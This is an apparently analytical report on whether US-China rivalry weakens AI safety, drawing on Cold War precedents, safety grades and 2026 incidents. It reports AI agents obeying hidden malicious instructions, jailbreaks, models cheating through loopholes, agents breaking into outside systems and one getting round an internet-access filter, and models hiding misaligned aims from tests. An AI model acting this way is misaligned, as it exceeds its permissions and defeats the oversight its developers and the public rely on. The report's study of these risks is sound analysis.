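The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it does not provide for routine inspections. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine producer.

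Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to America in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If they did assume this, they were racing a rival that had already ended its weapons program. The convention gave them no way to check, and their own government's cheating probably made them more willing to believe that the Americans were doing the same.

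In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people. According to Alibek, who heard the story second-hand, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security services took away hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. In 1994, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson published a map in *Science* showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

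The programme continued after the accident, and according to Alibek, the Soviet Union built a larger anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. NASA had investigated the Apollo fire in public and rebuilt the spacecraft, but Soviet officials could not openly investigate a leak from a plant that they claimed did not exist. For AI, this is a more worrying precedent than Apollo, because a government that hid a dangerous project from its rival would also have to hide the project's accidents.

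### Safety measures that rivalry encouraged

Fear of a rival has also led governments to take precautions. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could take many hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, now known as the hotline, and it began operating that August. Both governments used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 to prevent each other from misreading their naval movements.

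Washington would not have needed a hotline without a powerful rival, but that rival did not have to be its equal. In 1963 America had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union could already do terrible damage. This suggests that even if China were behind in AI, it could give Washington a reason to cooperate on preventing accidents. However, Washington and Moscow built the hotline only after a crisis had frightened them both, and it is dangerous to rely on a crisis to prompt cooperation.

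America had a reason to share warhead locks, a safety measure, with its enemy, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed as many Americans as an ordered one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The Soviet Union later developed its own coded locks, though it is unclear how much the American example influenced it. Sharing such a method gives away little military advantage as long as it doesn't reveal how the weapons work or how to get round the locks.

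### What happened without a rival

These cases are all famous, most of them because something went wrong, so examples of rivalry causing accidents are easier to find than programmes in which rivals took care. The cases do contain direct evidence of motive, such as the Air Force's reason for keeping armed bombers in the air. But we cannot infer from them how often rivalry makes organisations less safe, because nobody observed the same programmes without a rival.

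That comparison is hard even to define for the weapons programmes. Without the Soviet Union, the Air Force would probably have had no reason to fly bombers with hydrogen bombs at all, so there would have been no more careful version of the same flights to compare. AI is more like space travel in this respect, since companies would still want to build it without a foreign enemy.

In January 1986, long after America had won the race to the Moon, NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* although engineers at the company that built its booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rockets' seals fail. They did, and seven astronauts died. NASA was under pressure to fly often and to justify the shuttle's cost. The comparison with AI is rough, but this kind of haste can come from budgets and promises as well as from a foreign rival, so removing China from the AI race would not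 end it at American companies.

Organisations facing the same rivalry can also behave very differently. The Soviet and American navies were competing to put nuclear submarines to sea. In July 1961 the cooling system of a reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 failed, and eight of the men who worked to prevent a meltdown died of radiation within weeks. The American programme, under Admiral Hyman Rickover, was notorious for its strict training and inspections, and the US Navy says it has never had a reactor accident.

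## Safety work at American and Chinese AI developers

The leading American AI developers publish more about safety than Chinese developers do, and they let more outsiders test their models before release. It is less clear how much safer these practices make their models, or whether competition from China has made the American developers more or less careful.

### Grades for the main developers

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and a company's overall score is its average across the six areas. The table below leaves out the French company Mistral, which came last with 0.33, and two of the areas, governance and information sharing.

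| Developer | Country | Overall score | Testing for dangers | Harms so far | Safety policy | Plans for controlling advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US (London office) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
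| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |

The five American companies scored 1.78 on average, and the three Chinese companies scored 0.74. Nationality explains only part of the difference, since xAI, an American company, scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba. The best company received only a C+ overall.

The Chinese companies did better on harms than on anything else, and two of them beat Meta and xAI. Much of that grade comes from independent tests of how the models behave, so publishing documents does little to raise it. Several of the other areas mostly measure what companies disclose, so a company that tested its models carefully in private would still score badly on them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot check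 companies' claims or see how well they protect their models from theft.

Chinese companies' grades for harms may be too high, however. The experts also considered lawsuits and news reports, such as those alleging that xAI's Grok had produced sexual images of children. American courts and newspapers expose such cases more readily than Chinese ones.

The index also leaves out Moonshot, because the institute chose the companies in April, partly from a leaderboard, and Moonshot didn't release Kimi K3, then China's most prominent model, until July. Two of the 37 indicators reflect the institute's own interests, since companies score higher for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

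In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found promising signs that some of the weaker companies might catch up. Six months later, Zhipu's grade had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F, while Alibaba's was still D-. OpenAI's had also fallen, from C+ to C. The institute had added two indicators and a reviewer in the meantime, so small changes in a grade don't mean much.

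### Policies, tests and staff

In a safety framework, a company says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. All five American companies in the index have published one, but none of the three Chinese companies has. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers from several countries promised to publish such frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their commitments, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Thirteen Chinese companies have also signed domestic commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

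Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. It said it had more than ten technical staff working on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), and that it had commissioned no outside tests before releasing its latest model. It had a plan for keeping AGI under control but had not published it, because the field was changing quickly and much remained uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic listed their safety teams without saying how many people worked in them, so the survey cannot be used to compare staff numbers.

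Some of Zhipu's answers were better than OpenAI's. Zhipu reported a written policy of telling its regulator if tests showed that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whereas OpenAI had no such policy. Zhipu also said it had held a live emergency drill within the past year. The reviewers still criticized Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance, which they called "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI.

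Outside testing is an American advantage, but it has limits. The American and British government institutes and several specialist firms tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could hack, deceive people or help with biological weapons. They finished after many OpenAI staff had begun using the model, so their work did little to make that earlier use safer. They also needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before the release, and OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its own report on the model. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, though it says the payment does not depend on what they find. No company had run trials to measure how much its models in the index help people do dangerous work.

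The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote China's best-known safety framework with Concordia AI in 2025. For each danger, the framework sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross. In related tests of about 20 Chinese and Western models, no model crossed a red line, but the researchers found that models which reason step by step were generally more capable and less safe. The tests, which the newsletter Import AI compared to Western safety research, show that Chinese researchers are studying many of the same dangers as Western ones. However, the framework does not bind Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek.

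Counts of research papers have the same weakness. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models. The figure is now old, and it includes papers from anywhere in China, so it is weak evidence of what a Chinese company does before releasing a model.

Chinese companies may have become more careful since June. In the autumn, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Kimi had restricted help with hacking. Yet Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on conversations at an AI conference in Shanghai in July, says that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules. Several people there argued that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe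 by leaving laboratories with less compute for testing. This is plausible, but export controls were a main Chinese grievance in the same conversations, so the speakers had a reason to emphasise this argument.

### How the models behave in tests

CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It gave AI agents tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, followed those instructions 12 times as often as agents running on American models. Some sent fraudulent emails or ran harmful software in a simulation. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. *Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, repeated the 12-times figure in June 2026, when the model was a year old.

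Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. According to AI Safety in China, a think tank linked to the Chinese state tested models that write code and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in hacking. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also runs safety tests, but companies that expect to do badly can stay away because, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the academy invites companies to register.

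In December 2026 the American company Gray Swan published results that complicate the national comparison. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan measured how often models cheated by exploiting loopholes instead of doing a task properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's best models in 4.1%. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were among the worst, but the closed American models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also cheated in 50.9% and 62.8% of cases. Nvidia's open-weight model had the worst result of any model on hidden malicious instructions, at 94.3%.

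Most Chinese models in such tests are open-weight and most American ones are closed, so a poor Chinese result may reflect how a company releases its models, how much it spends on safety, or both. Nvidia's results suggest that openness matters. A fairer comparison would use Chinese and American models that are similar in ability and released in the same way.

### Open-weight models

A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can correct the model, watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. It can do none of these things to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For example, when Kimi's developers limit the help their own service gives with hacking, the restriction does not apply to downloaded copies run elsewhere.

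Safeguards built into a model are also easy to remove. Training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can teach it to comply. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on ten examples, for less than $0.20, undid much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune. Anyone with an open-weight model can do the same without the developer's knowledge.

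A model's size offers some protection against misuse. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2,800 gigabytes, about 20 times the memory of one Nvidia H200 chip. Few individuals own enough chips to run a model this large, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent them.

Open release has advantages for safety too. Outsiders can test the model without asking the developer, examine its internal workings and publish whatever they find. Moonshot, for example, could not edit the British and American institutes' conclusions about Kimi K3. A developer can also try to remove the safeguards itself before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. It tested how dangerous the model could become by training it to be better at biology and hacking. Özcan, Petropoulos and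 Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that better technical safeguards, new standards and preparation by society could reduce the danger.

Defenders have some warning because the best open-weight models are still months behind the best closed ones. If a closed American model can break into computers in a new way, its developer can restrict access while software companies fix the weaknesses it finds. An open-weight model with the same skill might appear four to seven months later, based on the British estimate of the gap in hacking. If Chinese companies caught up with American ones and still released the weights of their best models, that warning would largely disappear.

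Chinese developers might stop releasing their models openly if they took the lead. Giving models away is a sensible way for a company that is behind to win users, but a company with the best model would gain more by charging for it. The danger from open release could therefore be greatest just before China takes the lead.

Openness matters more for misuse than for loss of control. The first system able to escape human control would probably be one of the most capable, and those are now closed. But if an open-weight model later gained that ability, nobody could find and switch off every copy.

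### Promises that depend on rivals

Economic theory does not settle whether competition makes companies less careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A business with fewer costly accidents can take customers from the others, so competition leads businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. The developer may spend too little, because the businesses keep part of the benefit. The model leaves out catastrophic risks. The market would give a company much less reason to prevent a catastrophe, because many of the people harmed would never have been its customers.

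Companies' policies are better evidence that competition weakens safety. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that promise in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute said this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

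Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has let it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, and would announce any change to its requirements publicly. The clause lets OpenAI drop precautions that achieve nothing because a rival has already released something just as dangerous. But it also means that the least careful developer can lead others to relax their standards.

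Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses both apply to American and Chinese rivals, but they would work differently. When Anthropic changed its policy, OpenAI and Google were much closer to it than any Chinese company was, so Anthropic would have lacked a significant lead even if China had had no AI industry. China would matter more if it reached parity, because Anthropic could then decline to pause even if the US government had made every other American company slow down. China already matters more to OpenAI's clause, because the most likely trigger is a powerful open-weight model with removable safeguards, and most such models are Chinese.

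In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing AI development, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. Neither promised to go first. China is an explicit reason for their hesitation, and a convenient one, because a company can support a pause in principle without expecting to have to carry it out.

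### Shorter tests and faster releases

Reports of hurried safety testing mostly attribute it to competition from American rivals. The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test models, after allowing months for earlier ones. The newspaper attributed the change to competition, naming Meta, Google and xAI.

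Chinese competition has also affected OpenAI's timing. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and said that his company would bring forward some releases. His statement is direct evidence that OpenAI hurried, but not that it skipped any tests. According to bturtel, in *Flooding the AI Frontier*, OpenAI also admitted that Chinese models were a motive for releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI cannot recall that model, but it did study the worst that people might do with it.

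American officials cite China much more openly than the companies do. When the journalist Ross Douthat asked Vice-President JD Vance in May 2025 about pausing AI development, Vance worried that if only America paused, Americans might end up enslaved to AI under Chinese influence. A December 2025 executive order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, described the United States as in a race with its adversaries. Both statements fit the possibility that China's rise would weaken AI safety in America mainly by making Washington reluctant to impose common rules.

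The American government has nevertheless delayed some of its own companies' best models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Officials feared the models' hacking abilities, and the administration accepted a delay to learn more, although it often invoked China. But it is unclear how far the government could repeat this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that no single American institution clearly controls release decisions, and that a new process for evaluating models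 is voluntary.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work over safety in 2026, which shows that competition does not always override safety. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its newest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside evaluations of hacking and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

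On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round a filter meant to limit its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models whenever they involved tools. A week later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

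The reported reasons for these decisions were about the companies' own systems, not what any rival was doing. Both companies also slowed down within weeks of Kimi K3's release, which counts against the idea that fear of China determines how fast they move, though the model's poor results at hacking may have reassured them.

The companies lost little ground to their American rivals by pausing. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed parts of their work in August, so neither left the other entirely free to pull ahead. OpenAI took a greater risk by delaying GPT-6.1, since Anthropic could continue improving its models, but the delay was short. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 cheated least of the models in Gray Swan's tests, but without comparable results for GPT-6.1 it is impossible to say how much the delay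 helped.

Most of the pauses followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies and exposed them to investigations. These pauses show that a developer can stop for a few weeks after something goes wrong. Shelving GPT-6.1 is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on a danger it had found in its own tests, before any customer used the model. Neither company has shown that it would accept a delay of many months while a rival continued.

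### How to tell Chinese competition from American

American developers compete with one another and with China at the same time, so one cannot tell which rivalry makes them hurry just from the fact that they do. Researchers would need events that changed one rivalry and left the other much the same. DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3 were sudden advances by Chinese competitors. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies should do the opposite, holding Chinese developers back without directly affecting competition between American ones.

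For each model, researchers would need to know when the final version was ready, when outside testers received it, when the company released it, and which planned tests the company cancelled. They would also need quarterly figures for the compute and staff time each developer used for safety work, and internal records of why it changed deadlines. Companies publish little of this information. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and those evaluators could collect much of this information if their agreements allowed.

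If fear of China shortens testing, American developers should have tested less after R1 and Kimi K3, and should test for longer if the November rule slows Chinese companies. The effect should be strongest for products such as website-building tools, where Chinese models compete most closely, and weakest where they are far behind. If competition among American companies matters more, test periods should shrink when another American company is about to release a model, whatever is happening in China. The same records from Zhipu and DeepSeek would show whether losing access to American chips reduces the compute they spend on safety tests. There have been only a few such events, and more capable models need longer tests anyway, so researchers would have to compare several developers over several years.

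## Whether the Chinese state would notice and stop a dangerous AI

If a developer misses a danger in its own AI system, or sees the danger and continues anyway, only a government can force it to stop. The case for a stronger China depends mainly on the belief that the Chinese government would do this more readily than the US government, though for reasons few outsiders admire.

### A party afraid of losing power

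In *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, a podcast interview from May 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked the political scientist Victor Shih how China's leaders would respond as AI grew more powerful. Shih, who directs a centre on China at the University of California, San Diego, said the Communist Party fears that a hostile actor, abroad or at home, will set off an AI that undermines its authority. The party therefore wants a way to stop everything, he said, and to its leaders "developing the brakes is just as important as developing the AI". He expected it to place people in every agency and company that used advanced AI to halt it if necessary. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek already had such people, because every major Chinese internet company does.

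Part of Shih's evidence was a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees science and technology. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China must invest in AI but can't go all out until it knows what the brakes are.

A 2026 essay on LessWrong built on these remarks to argue that a party preoccupied with keeping power would see an uncontrollable AI as a threat to its rule, much like an invasion. On this view, a low opinion of the party's motives is a reason to trust it to stop such an AI. The essay's author compared this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the American government acts only after a whistleblower leaks a memo about a misaligned system. The author thought the official oversight that saves America in the scenario's happier ending was close to normal practice in China. The author claimed no special expertise, and the argument assumes that an AI out of control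 is much more likely than an obedient one.

Shih did not go that far. When Patel asked what would make the staff at DeepSeek shut down an AI, his first example was one that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than the censors could remove it. In that example the party loses control of what people read, but the AI may be doing exactly what its users ask. An AI that seemed loyal and helped the party keep order would arouse much less suspicion, whatever its real aims.

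Shih also blamed the party's instinct to hold on to power for much of China's bad policy. He said the party would accept some deaths, or a few years of slower growth, rather than give up power by, for instance, letting scientists become more independent. Independent scientists are the people most likely to discover that a prized AI system is dangerous, so the same instinct that would make the party want to stop such a system could also keep it from learning about the danger.

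To stop a dangerous AI, a state must detect the danger, the news must reach someone with authority, that person must decide to act, and the order must work. If any step fails, the system keeps running. Suppose China always enforced its orders but had only a one-in-two chance of completing each of the three earlier steps. It would then stop one dangerous system in eight. A country with a three-in-four chance at every step would stop nearly one in three. These numbers are invented, but they show why China's power over its companies isn't enough to establish that it would stop a dangerous AI.

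### What Chinese regulators look for

China regulates AI mainly through its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Since March 2022 companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and to assess the risks themselves. In August 2023 the CAC and other agencies extended similar duties to providers of public chatbots, who must also carry out a security assessment. But the 2023 rules exempt models that companies develop and use without offering to the public. Developers test and use their best models privately before releasing them, so the rules would probably not yet cover the first system able to escape human control.

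The content of the tests comes from a national standard that took effect in November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It lists 31 kinds of risk and suggests a minimum number of test questions for each.

| Group of risks | Kinds of risk | Questions for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
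| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Errors in sensitive services such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

About 35% of these 1,130 questions cover the group of risks on socialist core values, which includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also violence and pornography. A company's full set must contain at least 2,000 questions. The suggested list of banned keywords favors this group more heavily, with at least 200 for each risk in it and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Another set of questions checks that the model does not simply refuse to discuss China's political system. None of the 31 risks concerns an AI that resists its operators, copies itself or breaks into computers.

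Some of this testing would be familiar to a Western regulator. According to *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an earlier version of the requirements covered widely recognised problems such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, alongside rules on how to answer questions about Chinese history.

The standard's pass mark shows that it is meant to control what models say. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. A regulator can tolerate that failure rate if the failures are offensive sentences that the company can filter out later, but the test would be useless against a system that needs to escape only once. A misaligned model that was hiding its aims would also have little trouble giving acceptable answers.

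Other parts of the standard would help more. Companies must repeat their safety assessments after important updates, employ people to monitor the service, and check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. But CSET's translators doubt that the government can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

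China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is much closer to the concerns of people who fear losing control of AI. Experts from government bodies, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped write it under the CAC's guidance, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The experts wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also warned that AI could help terrorists acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025).

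This is the best documentary support for Shih's argument. Sheehan and Singer themselves say the party fears that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control. But the framework is not legally binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first edition as a "toolbox" rather than a law. Sheehan and Singer add that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk.

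The framework could be a sign of stricter rules to come. It warned about emotional dependence on humanlike AI, and rules on such services took effect on 15 July 2026. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling customised humanlike agents before the deadline. The framework also warned that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, yet Moonshot was able to release Kimi K3 that summer. Beijing can turn a warning into a rule within a year, but it has acted faster on emotional dependence than on powerful open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released.

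China still has no dedicated AI law. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court told judges how to apply existing laws to AI disputes, including when to order companies to hand over records from self-driving cars (National Law Review, *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*). Such powers help after someone has been hurt. Detection may improve, since the government said in May that it was working on "comprehensive legislation" (Zhang 2026, *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws*).

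### Officials who hide bad news

The first known cases of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, and officials there told the public almost nothing until February. On 3 April 2003 the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases and that the disease was under control. Jiang Yanyong, a military surgeon, knew of about 60 patients in one hospital. He wrote to two television stations, which did not broadcast his letter, and *Time* magazine then published his figures. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's official count from 37 to 339.

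China then built a computer network for hospitals to report dangerous infections directly to the national authorities. The *New York Times* later reported that when patients with an unknown pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept the cases off the network. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned colleagues in a private chat on 30 December. Four days later the police made him sign a statement that he had spread false claims. For more than a week in January, while provincial politicians held their annual meetings, the city reported no new cases. On 20 January the national government confirmed that the disease was spreading between people, and three days later it closed off Wuhan.

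In both epidemics Beijing acted forcefully once the truth was out, but it had already lost weeks. A delay of that length could be fatal if an AI were copying itself. The failure in Wuhan is especially worrying because China had built a system after SARS to prevent it, and officials who would suffer for reporting bad news found a way around it.

AI developers' local backers could have the same incentive. Shih told Patel that local governments help finance AI start-ups, often with borrowed money. A city that had borrowed to support a laboratory would lose money and prestige if the laboratory's best model turned out to be dangerous. But China has few leading developers, and they attract far more attention from Beijing than a hospital ward does. If Shih is right about the people placed inside companies, their warnings might pass through fewer people, but they would still risk being known for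 stopping a national champion.

A worried employee could try to go over their heads. In China, according to the LessWrong essay, such a person would have to find an official who wanted to hear the warning and could understand it, rather than speak out publicly. Speaking out is dangerous even for people who turn out to be right. National investigators told the police to withdraw their reprimand of Li only after he had died of COVID-19 in February 2020. The authorities detained Jiang for several weeks in 2004, after he asked the party to reconsider its verdict on the Tiananmen protests. Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer who filmed in Wuhan during the outbreak, received a four-year prison sentence.

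Chinese officials sometimes learn about a dangerous project from the press. In November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* revealed that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, was trying to produce gene-edited babies, and he announced that twins had already been born. The authorities, who had the power to stop him all along, then halted his work, and a court sent him to prison for three years.

Chernobyl, which the essay also mentions, fits the argument. In 1983 Soviet specialists found that inserting the control rods in reactors of Chernobyl's design could briefly increase the power instead of reducing it. They did not properly warn the operators, even though the state had complete authority over its nuclear industry. On 26 April 1986 the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which inserted the rods, and the reactor exploded shortly afterwards.

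### Engineers, long plans and Xi

A common claim in China's favour is that its leaders are engineers who understand technical danger and plan decades ahead. One commenter on *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, who had done business in China, said that senior leaders readily discuss complex systems and second-order effects, and are good at recognising credible experts. The commenter was also impressed that China could carry out decades-long plans and still change quickly, as when it went almost cashless.

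China's top leaders are no longer mostly engineers by training. In 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making group, had trained as engineers. Of the seven chosen in 2022, Xi studied chemical engineering, Ding metallurgy, and Li Qiang, the premier, agricultural mechanisation. The other four studied philosophy, politics, economics or literature. Shih says that the wider Politburo includes graduates of China's best engineering programmes who know a lot about science, but that whether they know how to govern is "a somewhat different question", and that some never had to learn how supply and demand work.

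China's record of long planning is also mixed, and with AI it matters more to notice that a plan has gone wrong than to stick to it. China's first high-speed line designed for 350 kilometres an hour opened in 2008, and it has since built the largest high-speed network in the world. But the one-child policy was also a long plan with technical backing. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Just One Child* (2008), traced it partly to Song Jian, a missile scientist who used the mathematics of control systems to project China's population a century ahead, though other scholars think political leaders had already made up their minds. Birth rates had fallen steeply before the policy began in 1980, yet the government kept it for 35 years and now struggles to persuade people to have more children.

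Xi's position makes mistakes harder to correct. Shih told Patel that members of the Politburo once had some autonomy in their own fields, but now risk a purge if Xi thinks they are stalling. Members of the Standing Committee used to argue, and sometimes overruled the party leader, but Xi has moved many decisions into small groups that he chairs, where nearly everyone else ranks below him and no one dares to contradict him.

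China's response to COVID-19 after Wuhan illustrates the danger. Strict lockdowns saved many lives at first, but the government kept them in place long after vaccines were available and the virus had become much harder to contain. It abruptly ended them in December 2022, shortly after street protests, when many elderly people were still not fully vaccinated. If Xi had publicly committed China to winning a contest over AI, his subordinates might be just as slow to tell him that the leading Chinese system was unsafe.

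Xi does hear from experts, however. Shih has spoken to people who lectured to the Politburo, and they said they were asked unscripted questions afterwards. He suspects that Xi is better prepared on policy than American leaders, and he considers Ding one of the better people in the leadership to have in charge of AI. If an expert or official convinced Xi that a system threatened the party, China could act without winning a vote or a court case. But Shih also says that Xi cares about technology mainly because of competition with the United States, and "he wants to win". China's response would then depend on whether Xi worried more about the threat to the party or about losing to the United States.

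### Orders that industries obeyed

The evidence for enforcement is much stronger. On 3 November 2020, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing of Ant Group, a payments and lending company, two days before its shares were due to start trading. The listing would have raised more than $34 billion, a world record. Ten days before the suspension, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Regulators also had a real financial worry, because Ant kept only about 2% of the loans it arranged on its own books and left banks with most of the risk.

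In July 2021 the Communist Party and the State Council ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profit and barred them from raising money on the stock market. This wiped out most of a huge industry. New Oriental, one of the biggest companies, later said it had dismissed 60,000 people. Few governments would knowingly do that to a popular and profitable industry. The order closed companies more effectively than it ended tutoring, because many parents then hired tutors secretly.

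Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison with AI because it also needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. China banned it in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining fell to zero that summer but was back to about a fifth by January 2022, apparently because miners were operating in secret. The estimate relied on internet addresses, which miners can disguise. The police would find the training of a leading AI model more easily than a hidden mine, because training takes far more computing power in one place, though running copies of a finished model would be easier to hide than training one.

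Chinese AI companies have shown that they can act together at short notice. During the national university entrance examination in June 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot switched off or limited their chatbots' ability to read photographs so that candidates could not use it to cheat. The government did not publish an order requiring this, and the companies probably didn't need one.

None of these businesses was central to a contest with the United States, so the government gave up much less by stopping them than it would by stopping its best AI developer. It has also become friendlier to technology companies as the economy has weakened. In February 2025 Xi met business leaders, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The crackdowns show that the state can stop a private company when it decides to, but a military AI laboratory would have more powerful protectors.

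### The same four steps in America

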